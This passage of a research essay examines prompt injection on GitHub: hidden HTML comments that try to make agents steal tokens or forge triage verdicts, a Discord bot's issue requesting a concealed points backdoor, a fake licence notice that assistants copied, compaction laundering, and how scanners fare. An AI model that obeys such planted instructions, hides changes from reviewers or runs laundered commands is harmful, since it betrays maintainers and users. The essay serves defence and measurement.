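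It is hard to tell from this census how often bots repost hostile text under a trusted name, because its first filter discarded posts by known bot accounts. The filter made sense for a study of who hides text for agents, since bots leave technical markers in nearly everything they post. But it would also have excluded any hostile passage that a known bot reposted.

### Project text under an outsider's name

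Maintainers' text can also be copied under an outsider's name. When an outsider's issue or pull request includes the project's template text, an author-based label lowers the maintainers' words to `none` or `unapproved`. This rarely does much harm to the project's own agent, because the template is also a file in the repository. But anyone who studies attacks by author will blame the wrong people, so Nakibly and Babo checked for template text before they assigned authorship.

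For each repository with a suspicious item, they collected every version of its templates since August 2025 and compared the hidden text in the item with the hidden text in the templates. They counted a match in any of three cases:

- The two texts were the same apart from case, punctuation and spacing.
- One contained the other, and the shorter was at least half as long as the longer.
- Their sets of words overlapped by at least 85%, measured as the number of words in both texts divided by the number in either.

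The check still missed some template text. The manual review found hidden text from the project in another 50 items that outside contributors had posted. In 18 of them, the item also contained hidden text that wasn't from the template. For the other 32, the check had found no matching template, often because the project kept none where GitHub looks for them or because no saved version matched. The project's hidden text restricted or steered the contributors' own agents, for example by asking them to identify themselves.

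The loose matching is sensible for a count, since contributors often make small changes to a template as they fill it in, but it would make a poor security filter. An outsider could take a long template comment, add an instruction of nearly the same length, and still match under the containment rule. He could also delete the word "not" from a long enough warning and keep more than 85% of its words. The census may have missed such an attack, though there is no sign that anyone has tried one. The low trust label on template text is therefore more defensible than it looks, because the outsider controlled the copy he submitted even though the maintainers wrote the template.

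### The Kings_Herald request

Kings_Herald is a small game bot for Discord, a chat service. Users can request new features in the chat. The bot files each request as a GitHub issue, and the owner has a coding agent implement it. StudioCMS's *Artemis Discord Bot* can also open a GitHub issue from a Discord message or thread.

In September 2026, the Kings_Herald bot filed issue #21, a request for a new command. According to Nakibly and Babo, the request also contained a backdoor that would award the requester an enormous number of points whenever anyone used the command. It included instructions for the agent to keep this part from reviewers and a suggested way to disguise the requester's name in the code. This backdoor affected only points in a game, but the same method would work for a request to add a hidden administrator.

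The requester needed no access to the repository and possibly no GitHub account. GitHub's author association can describe only the account the bot used, not the requester.

The passage about the points was in an HTML comment, which the issue's page did not display, so an owner who checked the page before starting his agent would not have seen it. Nakibly and Babo don't explain how the passage got into a comment. If the requester typed the comment markers himself, other people on Discord could have seen the whole message, because Discord shows such markers as ordinary characters. The text would have become hidden only when the bot passed it to GitHub unchanged.

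Nakibly and Babo do not report whether the agent built the backdoor. They later gave the issue to five models, none of which carried out the hidden request. This result is weak evidence about the real agent, because the test recorded only each model's first response. A coding agent would normally read the existing code first and decide whether to build the backdoor several steps later.

They also don't name the account that posted the issue, but their totals narrow it down. They found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests. Owners' accounts posted 13 of these, but 11 were copies of one bait issue that an account filed in its own repositories, which leaves two. Of the other 30, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project and one from an account since deleted. Issue #21 was still online in November, so it most likely came from either the owner's account or an unaffiliated one.

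The owner's account seems the more likely of the two, though the evidence is not conclusive. A bot needs GitHub credentials to file issues, and in a hobby project the easiest ones to use are the owner's. The census also excluded attacks that owners had planted to test their own agents. A bot that relays other people's words could explain an attack from an owner's account that is neither a test nor bait.

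If the bot did use the owner's account, GitHub's integrity filtering would label the issue approved, and the default filter would let it through. So would lockdown mode, because the owner can change the code. If the bot used an unaffiliated account, the issue would get the level none, and the default filter would remove it along with every other request from the bot, leaving the agent with nothing to build. To get the system working again, the owner would have to put the bot on his list of trusted users, approve its issues one at a time, or lower the minimum level. Trusting the bot or lowering the minimum would admit issue #21. Approving each issue would give him a chance to stop it, provided he read the raw text.

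## How AI output carries outside text into trusted commits and comments

Outside text is harder to trace in AI output than in a pasted log. The pasted log keeps the outsider's wording, so anyone who suspects it can search for that wording. But a model that reads the log writes something new, such as a summary, a patch or a reply. If a maintainer posts that text, it gets her trust label, and it may pass on the outsider's instructions to an agent even if it shares no sentences with the log.

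### What can happen to a hostile line

Suppose the maintainer asks her coding assistant to write up the crash for her colleagues instead of pasting the log herself. The assistant might quote the log, including the hostile line. It might mistake the line for a fact about the project and write, in its own words, that agents working on this bug can skip a security check. Or it might follow the line and leave a check out of its proposed fix without saying so.

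A later agent that reads the quotation or the paraphrase receives the outsider's instruction under the maintainer's name, while one that reads the weakened fix receives only bad code. Bad code is a different harm from an injection and can do more damage. A filter that looks for instructions would find nothing to remove, so the remedy is to review and test the code. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) studies a similar case, in which an attacker plants an entry with no detectable payload in an agent's long-term memory. The entry passes screening and then competes with legitimate entries whenever the agent looks something up.

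Paraphrase is the hardest case to trace, because the instruction survives in different words. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, calls the general problem safety attribute laundering. A system loses track of where something came from, and the rewritten version then appears to have more authority than its origin justifies, even if the content is accurate. The survey describes a test, AuthMem-Bench, that gives an agent two histories containing the same statement. In only one history, the statement comes from a source that permits the agent to act on it. The agent fails if it condenses the histories into memories it can't tell apart.

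Rewriting also makes hostile text harder to remove. Maintainers who find the original line can search for exact copies, but that search will miss paraphrases. Chen and colleagues cite an attack called SkillJack, in which an agent turns poisoned records into a reusable skill. In 80% of the attacks that worked through such a skill, the effect persisted after the original records were deleted.

### How much agents write, and under whose name

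Agents started more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026). @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of the same annual report, puts the September total at 110 million and says the data exclude spam and identifiable bots. The figures seem to include private repositories.

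The visible share in public repositories is lower. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), from a commercial tracker, found public signs of an agent on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests at the end of November. This is a minimum because many agents leave no sign. The tracker's weekly counts for GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's Jules also fell by 99% or more within four weeks, which looks like a measurement fault.

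In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories. Among projects with at least one AI-attributed commit, such commits rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The share has probably risen a good deal since then, given what happened to pull requests.

The share of issue and pull request comments that people write with AI is much less clear. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran AI-text detectors on comments inside source code, not on discussion posts. AI systems do take part in discussions, and *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examines AI reviewers that comment on pull requests written by other AI systems.

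Agents' work appears on GitHub in three main ways:

| How the work appears | Example | Account that an author-based label would use |
|---|---|---|
| Under a person's account, with no mark | Nearly all Codex commits | The person's |
| Under a person's account, with a co-author line | Most marked Claude Code commits | The person's |
| Under a bot account | Devin, Copilot's cloud agent | The bot's |

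A co-author line in a commit message names an additional author, whom GitHub displays alongside the main one (*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, 2026). A colleague can see from it that an agent was involved, but GitHub's rules for setting an item's trust level don't mention it. Khosravani and Mockus checked 146 commits whose messages carried a genuine agent mark. They judged that a person had written only seven of them, with the agent as co-author, and that the agent had written or formatted the rest. So when a maintainer's name appears beside an agent's co-author line, the agent has usually written or formatted the commit.

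Searching for bot accounts misses most of this activity. In one of Khosravani and Mockus's datasets, it found 28,154 Claude Code commits, or 3.3% of the 850,157 they found by also reading commit messages. Codex commits are even harder to detect. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), they appear under the developer's own login, and fewer than 2% carry any mark. Squash merging can also erase the marks an agent leaves.

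Attribution can be incomplete even in a project that tries to record it accurately. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) audits the 2,778 commits in a project where people and agents wrote a machine-checkable proof. Agent-named accounts made 464 of the commits, and another 324 listed an agent as co-author, for a total of 28.4%. The true share is higher because the earliest agent sessions used the developers' own credentials and added no co-author line.

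Outside text can also get a trusted label without a person reposting it. If Copilot opens a pull request to fix an outsider's issue, the description starts at `approved` because Copilot is a trusted bot, even if Copilot took part of the description from the issue.

A maintainer could still justify the label if she checked everything her agent wrote, but reviewers seem to be giving each line less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers left 36% as many comments per changed line on pull requests with traceable AI use as they had left on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer of them. Amplifying found that 56% of 268 merged agent pull requests, all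 from repositories that an organisation owned or that had at least ten stars, had no human reviewer besides the author.

### The licence notice that assistants copied

In September 2025, the AI security company HiddenLayer demonstrated that a coding assistant could reproduce an instruction during ordinary work. *Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025) describes a template repository whose README contained a hidden comment. The comment was disguised as a licence notice and included an instruction to copy the notice into every file the assistant created or edited. When HiddenLayer asked Cursor, an AI code editor, to create a project from the template, Cursor wrote a new README containing the same hidden comment. It also followed an instruction in the comment to insert a line of code, which was relatively harmless in the demonstration.

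A single hidden comment could cause harm in two ways. The copied comment could instruct the next agent that read the README. The inserted code contained no instruction for an agent, but it could harm whoever ran it.

Yeung attributes the result partly to the importance coding assistants give software licences. Many real licences require developers to keep a notice with the code, so the request looks routine. If the developer then commits the new README to her project's default branch, the notice becomes `merged` text, even though she hasn't pasted anything.

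Yeung reports that three other coding assistants, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the notice into new files, but illustrates this only for Cursor. Yeung names no models and gives no success rates. The post shows that these products could spread an instruction in 2025, but not how often they did so or whether they still would.

Yeung also points out two weaknesses in the attack. Some interfaces show the user the hidden comment as the assistant writes it, and the attack tends to change many files at once, which a developer is likely to notice if she has to approve each change. Both weaknesses matter only if somebody looks at what the assistant wrote.

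### How a summary loses the origin of a note

The licence notice survived word for word, but long-running agents have more opportunities to paraphrase text because they regularly summarise what they have read. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation fills that window, the agent compacts it by having a model write a summary, then continues from the summary alone.

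In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested how nine coding agents handle outside text at this step. The paper is an October preprint by a single author at the security company Pixee, and most of its samples are small.

Before compaction, each message has a role, which records whether it came from the user, the model or a tool. The contents of a file or web page count as tool output. Five of the agents turn the conversation into one string before summarising it and identify each speaker only by a short label in the text. They don't prevent a file from containing text that looks like one of these labels, so the summarising model can't distinguish an outsider's imitation from a message the user typed. As in SQL injection, structure and data share the same string. The other four agents keep each message's role in a separate field, which the contents of a file can't change.

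Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in tool output for all nine agents, and ran each agent's own summarising instructions on three models. A trial counted as laundering if the summary recorded the approval as the user's standing instruction, with no sign that it had come from elsewhere. A language model scored the summaries, and a model from a different family gave the same scores to all 18 it rechecked.

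| Agents | Role information the summariser receives | Trials with laundering |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Labels within the text | 15 of 15 for each agent |
| OpenHands | Labels within the text | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Labels within the text | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | A separate field | 0 of 15 for each agent |

The split suggests that the agents' code matters more here than the choice of model. In a separate comparison on pi, laundering occurred in 87% of trials when the planted text imitated a user's message and in 6% when the same words appeared without the imitation. Further summarising didn't help, as the verdict stayed the same over five rounds of compaction in 52 of 54 sequences.

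Keeping roles in a separate field prevents the text from being falsely attributed to the user, but doesn't remove it. Codex's summaries usually still contained the approval, attributed to a document. A later model can discount the approval if it takes that attribution into account.

The protection also ends when the agent posts something. GitHub records one account for a whole comment and has no field for which sentences came from a tool. An agent could keep perfect track of its sources during a session and then mix text from them together in a pull request description.

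Dabirsiaghi did not test that last step, but another of his experiments indicates how it might happen. He planted a false rule against editing a file, gave the resulting summary to a fresh agent, and assigned it a task that required editing that file. The agent's plan avoided the file in 92% of trials, compared with 98% when the user had given the rule and 6% when nobody had. Every plan based on the false rule cited it as a reason. If the agent posted such a plan as a comment from a maintainer's account, the next agent would read the outsider's rule as the maintainer's. The percentages are approximate for real products because some trials used a simplified stand-in for how Codex and Gemini CLI pass on a conversation.

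The most direct fix is for the agent to escape labels, rewriting any text in a file that looks like a label so that it can't pass for a real one. Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to the developers of all five affected agents. He also tested a program that compares what the summary attributes to the user with what the user typed. A version that required an exact match rejected 72–100% of the legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase. Another version checked whether a claim resembled the outside text more than the user's messages. It caught 77% of the laundering and wrongly downgraded 2% of the legitimate content. He expects that an attacker could evade it by copying the user's way of writing.

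### Whether newer models break the chain

Newer models sometimes refuse injected instructions, which can keep an agent that reads hostile text from passing it on. Two of the three newer models that GitInject tested on malicious configuration files resisted them, and the agent in Dabirsiaghi's live trials also resisted at first.

In those trials, a scripted user worked with the real pi agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent fetched a setup guide from the web. In the trials where the guide contained a planted false approval for running a command, the agent never ran the command on first reading. In the trial the paper describes in detail, it inspected the command, declined to run it, and saved a shortened guide, with a warning, to the repository. The shortened guide omitted the false approval, which shows that rewriting can remove hostile text as well as spread it.

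The conversation that the agent later compacted included its refusal, which survived in roughly half of the summaries. In the trial described in detail, the summary kept the agent's concerns about the command but added that the user had approved it. When the user asked what came next, the agent ran the command. It did so after compaction in three of six trials with the planted text, and in none of five matching trials without that text.

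A clear refusal can protect the agent if the summary keeps it. In another experiment, Dabirsiaghi wrote a thorough inspection and refusal into the conversation before compaction. The summaries usually retained it, and the agent ran the command in only one of 40 trials with planted text. Some models also refuse to summarise a poisoned conversation. Claude Opus 5 did so in 10 of 18 trials, while the models from OpenAI and Zhipu never did. Refusing keeps the planted text out of the summary, but it leaves the agent unable to continue a long session.

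An attack's low success rate on first reading is therefore weak evidence that laundering is rare. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the two separately. In one test of Qwen2.5-3B, a small, older model, the immediate attack succeeded 8.3% of the time, but outside content took on a more authoritative form in memory 99% of the time. A stronger model might well do better on both measures, but improving on one wouldn't guarantee improving on the other.

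Refusals also seem to depend heavily on how dangerous the request looks. In Dabirsiaghi's live tests, an attempt to steal credentials never succeeded, even after laundering. One agent refused a command because of what it would do, while still wrongly believing that the user had approved it. A request to preserve a licence notice or leave a file alone gives a model much less reason to refuse.

The reply would also have to hold for every agent that reads the project's text, and developers use many different models. According to @IT, when GitHub Copilot users chose the model themselves, no single model received more than 25% of requests, and fast, lightweight models together received about a quarter. A maintainer may know how well her own agent resists injection, but she usually can't know which model helped write her colleague's comment.

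Even an agent that recognises an attack can spread it. A review agent may quote the injected text to warn the maintainer, and if the agent's account is trusted, the quotation gets the `approved` label. The next agent to read the quotation then has to recognise the attack itself, and the warning can help only if it is still attached.

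## How often hostile text appears on GitHub, and under whose name

An attacker's words can reach a trusted account by several routes, but how much a project should worry depends on how often people post hostile text and how often a trusted person or program then repeats it. Nakibly and Babo's November 2026 census is the first large measurement of hostile posts on GitHub. Nobody seems to have measured how often trusted accounts repeat them.

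### How the census worked

Nakibly and Babo scanned about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. Two thirds came from their own crawl, which collected the title and body of every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, along with the poster's author association. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, which extended the study back to August 2025 and supplied the comments and code reviews that the crawl left out. They also fetched the READMEs of the two million repositories that the most GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked.

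The researchers searched for hidden text rather than suspicious wording, because a trial with 3,721 typical injection phrases had produced 123 candidates, 116 of them false alarms. In issues, pull requests and comments, they looked only for HTML comments. A program then discarded posts by known bots, along with other technical markers, which left 4.9 million items with hidden text.

A fast language model, told to flag anything doubtful, flagged 34,448 of these items. A stronger model kept 13,141 of them, and the template check then removed 7,890 (60%) of those.

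Reviewers examined each of the remaining 5,251 items by hand, looking at the whole page, the repository and, when relevant, the code. They rejected 1,901 as false alarms or as owners' tests of their own agents. They also dropped 41 items that were either declared security tests or attacks on automated jobs with no AI, and 1,028 markers that no AI appeared to read. That left 2,281 findings in 435 repositories.

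Most of these were harmless. In 1,519 cases, projects were coordinating their own agents, for example by having one agent post a hidden claim on an issue so the others would leave it alone. Another 374 steered what an agent writes, often by telling an AI reviewer which language to use, and 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves. Only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Among the two million READMEs, 107 contained hidden text for agents, and four of those were attacks.

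The overall rate is about 16 findings per million items. Nakibly and Babo compare this with roughly 13 per million web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a similar study of the open web. Neither rate measures danger, because both include a good deal of text that is not an attack.

### What the attackers wanted

Nineteen of the 43 attacks were attempts to steal an agent's secrets. One was hidden in an ordinary-looking bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project. The report contained instructions, addressed by name to the project's duplicate-detecting agent, to encode an access token and copy it to a place where a later step might publish it. Another sixteen were attempts to get an agent to do a side task for the attacker. The other eight were attempts to forge an agent's verdict, for instance with a fake note to Microsoft's triage classifier saying that someone had already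 reviewed the issue and that the issue must pass.

Twenty-four of the attacks addressed a particular agent that the project runs, and 17 of those addressed a triage agent. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's workflow file.

The attackers also mostly used established accounts. The accounts behind 35 of the attacks still existed, and their median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years. Only two were less than a month old, so account age would be a poor substitute for an account's relation to the project. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an exploit works, but Nakibly and Babo counted them because the same services can receive real secrets.

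### Who posted the hidden text

| Account that posted it | Coordinating the project's agents | Steering what an agent writes | Restricting agents | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, member or collaborator | 1,135 | 132 | 146 | 13 |
| Contributor | 299 | 181 | 150 | 0 |
| No association | 3 | 29 | 34 | 29 |
| Project's bot or app | 53 | – | – | – |
| Deleted or unavailable | 29 | 32 | 15 | 1 |

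The associations in the first column of figures are from the time of posting. Those for steering and restricting text are the ones GitHub reported in November 2026. The attacks column includes seven issues that have since disappeared, which are counted under the owner's account because it posted them.

These figures are good evidence for author-based labels. Accounts with no association to the repository posted 95 pieces of hidden text for an AI, and 29 of them (31%) were attacks. Owners, members and collaborators posted 1,426, of which 13 (less than 1%) were attacks. These insiders also wrote 63% of the harmless hidden text, so a filter that removed everyone's hidden text would mostly disrupt projects' own arrangements.

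GitHub's association can understate someone's role, because it reports members of an organisation as contributors if they keep their membership private. Nakibly and Babo checked the accounts behind the 299 coordination notes from contributors against the commit history and found that they belonged to project leads. A filter that uses only the public association would treat these leads as `unapproved` and, at GitHub's default setting for public repositories, withhold about a fifth of the notes that projects write to coordinate their own agents.

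In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same markers, so checking the author would matter more if attackers began to imitate them. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real markers, and they didn't test whether the software that reads the markers checks who posted them.

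### Whose agent was the target

Whether an author-based label would have stopped an attack depends partly on whose agent the attack targeted. The last column below shows the result of applying GitHub's integrity filtering with the minimum set to `approved`.

| Attacks | Whose agent | Would the filter have withheld them? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 posts by outsiders | Mostly the project's own | Yes |
| 11 bait issues by one account | That of anyone who takes up the issue | No, the account owns the repositories |
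| 2 other posts from owners' accounts | Not identified | No |
| 4 READMEs | Visitors' | No, the text is in the project's main code |

One of the 30 outsiders has since deleted their account, so their lack of association with the project is inferred. The filter is also somewhat less useful against this group than it appears, because 17 of the 30 attacks targeted triage agents, which can't do their job unless the project lowers the minimum to `none`, and that setting would let all 17 through. The filter could have stopped the other 13 without taking away the agent's main work.

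The bait issues all appeared on one day in June. Any agent that took one on was supposed to star all of the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the repository before fixing anything. GitHub would correctly record the poster as the owner, but the agent belongs to someone else, who has no particular reason to trust that owner.

Nakibly and Babo do not say which attacks account for the other two posts from owners' accounts. The Kings_Herald request may be one of them.

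The READMEs contain only two distinct attacks, and each also appears in a renamed copy of the repository. One is the omron-subnet developer's instruction to buy a digital token. The other is an instruction in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 for any coding agent to download, launch and train the software from start to finish without asking its user for confirmation. The developers may have meant this as a convenience, but it counts as an attack because it removes a check that protects the user.

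If we count the bait issues as one person's stunt and set them aside, outsiders posted 30 of the other 32 attacks in issues and pull requests. Defenders of author-based labels are therefore largely right about hostile text that people post directly. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing outsiders' hidden text and keeping what a project's members and bots write. Their results support this for text that members and bots compose, but the census included no check of whether members and bots were repeating someone else's words.

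### Whether the attacks work

Nakibly and Babo tested whether these attacks could succeed by giving all 43 to five models, each acting as the kind of agent the attack targeted. The agents had simulated tools, so the researchers could record the actions a model requested without carrying them out. Each model received every item twice, once in full and once with the HTML comments removed. An action counted as compliance only if the model requested it with the hidden text present and not without it.

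Four models never complied with an attack: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The smallest and fastest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied with eight attacks (19%), one of them only partly. Seven of the eight targeted triage agents, which is a concern because a cheap, fast model is a natural choice for triage that runs on every new issue. No model complied when the HTML comments were removed.

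In some cases the models resisted the hidden text by not answering at all, which left the real task undone too. Opus returned no answer to 22 of the 43 full items, and Sonnet returned none to 16. After the hidden text was removed, Opus refused 6 items and Sonnet refused 4.

Luna complied with four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict, four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets and none of the 16 side jobs. The samples are small, with one response per attack, but of the three types, forgeries are most often disguised as official text. One successful forgery was a fake maintainer's note in Anthropic's `claude-code-action` repository. Checking the account that posted it would show that the note came from an outsider, unless a real maintainer had copied it into her own comment.

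The models received each item's title and text but apparently nothing about who posted it, so the replay can't show whether a model is more likely to obey hostile text that appears under a trusted name. The replay also recorded only the first response, so it would miss attacks that take effect later in a session, as the planted command did in some of Dabirsiaghi's live trials.

### Why the census would miss the pasted log

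If the maintainer in the running example put the log in a code block, the hostile line wouldn't be hidden, and the census's detector would skip it by design. The census also leaves out commit messages, code and agents' instruction files, where copied text can get GitHub's highest trust level.

Its coverage of comments, where maintainers would most often paste text, is thin as well. None of the 768 findings in comments and reviews was an attack, but all the comments came from GH Archive, which by August 2026 held only about 2% as many issues as the crawl recorded. If GH Archive's coverage of comments is similarly poor, a fair number of attacks could have been missed.

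A laundered attack could also have been in the data without being counted. If a maintainer unknowingly repeats an attack on her own agent, the text appears in her repository, under her account, and targets her software. This looks very much like an owner testing her own agent, and the reviewers excluded such tests. They saw the full page and may have spotted the difference, but when they checked where text came from, they compared it only with templates, not with earlier posts by other people. The screening model also received information about whether the repository's owner had posted an item, which may have made it less likely to flag text posted under the owner's name.

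Attacks stay up long enough for someone to copy them. When Nakibly and Babo fetched the 43 items again on 10 November, 34 still had their hidden text intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the attack. Others had closed the issue, which leaves its text readable by any agent. Injections on the open web also last a long time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* looked up earlier copies of pages that contained injections in October 2025 and found that 65% of the copies from a year before already had one.

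### What is known about copying

No study seems to have traced text copied from an outsider's post into a maintainer's and checked whether it was hostile. Some research on ordinary copying comes close, mostly because the copying interfered with what the researchers were trying to do.

In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information*, Ren, Shi and colleagues (2026) wanted to test how well AI models write commit messages when they can read the related issue. They first removed commits where the developer's message nearly repeated the issue's title, since a model could score well on those by copying. This removed 28,820 (38%) of the 76,484 commits they had matched to an issue in Apache Software Foundation projects. They had already excluded messages identical to the title, so the full share that echo a title is probably higher.

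That is a lot of text moving from issues into commits, but it doesn't measure how often outsiders' text is laundered. Maintainers file many issues themselves, and Ren and colleagues don't separate those from outsiders' issues, although their data record who opened each one. They also match text by similarity of meaning, so the matches include paraphrases. Apache projects have firm conventions for referring to issues in commit messages, so other projects may copy less. A title also leaves little room for an injection, though some attackers have succeeded with only a title.

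Longer passages can travel the same way. *Delving into Commit-Issue Correlation to Enhance Commit Message Generation Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers sometimes take whole sentences from an issue to explain a commit, but gives no frequency.

Ren and colleagues propose a tool that gives a model an issue's title and full description along with the code change, and has the model write the commit message. Across the models they tested, a standard measure of word overlap with the developers' own messages rose by an average of 23.6% when the model could read the issue. If an outsider wrote the issue, their description would automatically feed into text that GitHub labels `merged`. The study didn't include hostile issues, so it doesn't show whether an instruction in an issue would reach the commit message.

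*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined the standing instructions for agents in the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of 5,998 popular repositories. In 3.4% of the repositories, these files shared at least one paragraph, word for word, with files belonging to two or more other owners. About half of those repositories also had text from a generator or a software tool in their files. The other 104 had no such text. The same set of behavioural guidelines for coding agents appeared in 32 repositories. Separately, Zarzycki counted 93 repositories in which tools had inserted blocks of text into these files.

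Developers therefore reuse other people's instructions to agents, in the files where a hostile line would carry the most authority. But Zarzycki points out that matching text may come from a common source rather than from one project copying another. He wasn't looking for attacks, and he doesn't report how many of the shared paragraphs came from someone the project's developers had no reason to trust.

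### The measurement that would settle it

A direct study would first collect everything outsiders posted in a sample of repositories, including visible text, and record each account's association with the repository at the time. It would then collect what trusted accounts and bots later posted in the same repositories: comments, new issues, pull request descriptions, commits and instruction files. The census's crawl already includes four months of outsiders' issues and pull requests. The study would have to collect the comments anew, because GH Archive now misses too many of them.

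The best starting point for matching is the links between commits and issues, which GitHub records and which Wang and colleagues used to pair the two. Within each pair, a program could remove template text and then look for long runs of identical words. An identical passage doesn't prove copying, though, because a maintainer who reproduces a crash will get much the same log on her own machine. To show that she pasted the outsider's log, the researchers would need details that only his machine could have produced, such as his folder names or the exact time of the crash.

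They could estimate the remaining coincidences by reversing the comparison and matching outsiders' text against older trusted text, since a maintainer can't have copied something that didn't exist yet. This would overstate coincidence somewhat, because outsiders also copy from maintainers.

Text that an AI has rewritten is much harder to match to its source. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) compared issues and pull requests by meaning, and treated similar but unlinked pairs only as candidates, since similarity doesn't prove that one informed the other. *Launder-Bench* (2026) found that detectors could recover some similarity between agent-rewritten code and the original, but rarely enough to establish the source. If the same is true of prose, a study of GitHub could give a decent estimate of verbatim copying but perhaps only a lower bound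 for paraphrase.

The researchers would then have to find the hostile instructions among the matches by classifying them and reviewing them by hand, as in the census. To test whether an instruction works, they could give an agent the trusted post with and without the copied passage, several times each, and see whether its actions differ.

Measuring how often maintainers copy hostile text is difficult mainly because attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that maintainers copy a passage from one in twenty issues written by outsiders. The census's 30 attacks by outsiders would then yield one or two copies, and a study could easily find none. It would be more practical to measure how often maintainers copy *any* outside text and multiply that by the share that is hostile. But this assumes that maintainers copy hostile text as often as other outside text, which could be wrong in either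 direction. The true figure would be lower if attacks are hidden in HTML comments, which are lost when someone copies from the page, and higher if attackers write useful logs so that someone will paste them.

A smaller check is already possible because Nakibly and Babo have released every finding. Someone could search the same repositories for later posts and commits that repeat the wording of the 30 outsiders' attacks. Finding no copies would prove little with so few cases, but even one under a maintainer's name would be the first documented example of hostile text gaining a trusted label by being pasted.

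## Scanning the text, whoever posted it

An author-based label marks the pasted log as trusted because a maintainer posted it. A scanner is a program that checks text, whoever posted it, for prompt injection or for places where an injection could hide, before an agent reads it. The trust label then depends on the text's content, so the hostile line should get the same label in the maintainer's comment as in the outsider's issue.

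The best argument for scanning is that copying a passage changes its author-based label but not its words. A scanner therefore has a chance of catching the injected line wherever it turns up, including in a Dependabot description, a default merge message or an issue filed by a chat bot. It can also check text that has no GitHub author association, such as a vendor's documentation. Triage agents need a check like this because they have to read strangers' posts. If a project learns about a new attack, it can also rescan its old comments, whereas blocking the outsider's account doesn't remove the copy under the maintainer's name.

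A separate scanner can help even if the agent's own model is good at spotting injections. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on web pages with injections, both as detectors and as agents carrying out a task. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while working as agents.

### How scanners work

The simplest scanner searches text for a list of fixed phrases, such as a demand to disregard earlier instructions, and flags any text that contains one. It takes little compute, and anyone can see why it flagged something, but it misses attacks that are worded differently or written in another language. The hostile line in the log is disguised as a technical notice, so it may not contain any of the listed phrases.

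A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from examples of attacks and ordinary text. It scores each passage, and the system flags any that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Many classifiers can read only about 512 tokens at a time. Liu (2026) compared fifteen classifiers in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. The instructions for some specify splitting longer text into pieces, but he had to cut it short for most of the others. A 40-line log can easily exceed 512 tokens, and if it is cut short, a hostile line near the bottom might never reach the classifier. Splitting the log solves this but makes a false alarm more likely, because the classifier scores each piece separately.

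The third kind of scanner uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. It can follow context that a small classifier would miss, and the operator can give it the user's request. But it needs a model call for every item, and the judge itself has to read the hostile text. When Nakibly and Babo used models to classify hidden text in their census, they put the text between markers, removed any imitation markers from it, and told the model never to follow instructions in it.

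In deterministic cleaning, a program deletes HTML comments, invisible characters or other constructs that can hide text, and passes on the rest. The same input always gives the same output. Because the program doesn't judge meaning, an attacker can't get hidden text through by rewording it.

### What the census's scanners flagged

Nakibly and Babo's trial of a phrase list shows what such a scanner picks up on GitHub. They ran it on a month of posts, then removed the output of AI review tools and anything written by repository owners. Of the 123 candidates that remained, 116 were false alarms:

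- 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, such as "return exactly" or "new instructions".
- 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks.
- 12 were tests of programs that clean input or detect injections.
- 22 were other harmless text, including checklists, games and notices against AI.

The list raised few false alarms for the amount people post in a month, but 94% of what it flagged was harmless. A third of the false alarms came from people working on the problem the list was meant to detect.

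Language models did no better at picking out attacks. After the census's template check, 1,019 of the remaining items had a model's label of "attack", and human reviewers confirmed 32 (3%). Another 101 were markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents, 48 steered what an agent writes, and 8 restricted agents. The reviewers rejected the other 830. The model also mislabeled 11 real attacks as steering, a milder category.

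The 3% somewhat understates the model's performance as a security scanner. For example, the reviewers rejected owners' tests of their own agents, which contain real attack text that an operator might well want flagged. The model also saw only an item's title and hidden text, not the visible post around them. But it had information that a pure text scanner lacks. The screening stage received a rough description of who had posted each item, and the second stage received the repository's name.

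### The same sentence as policy and as attack

Many of these mistakes happen because repositories are full of blunt but legitimate instructions to agents, and the same words would be an attack if they came from an outsider.

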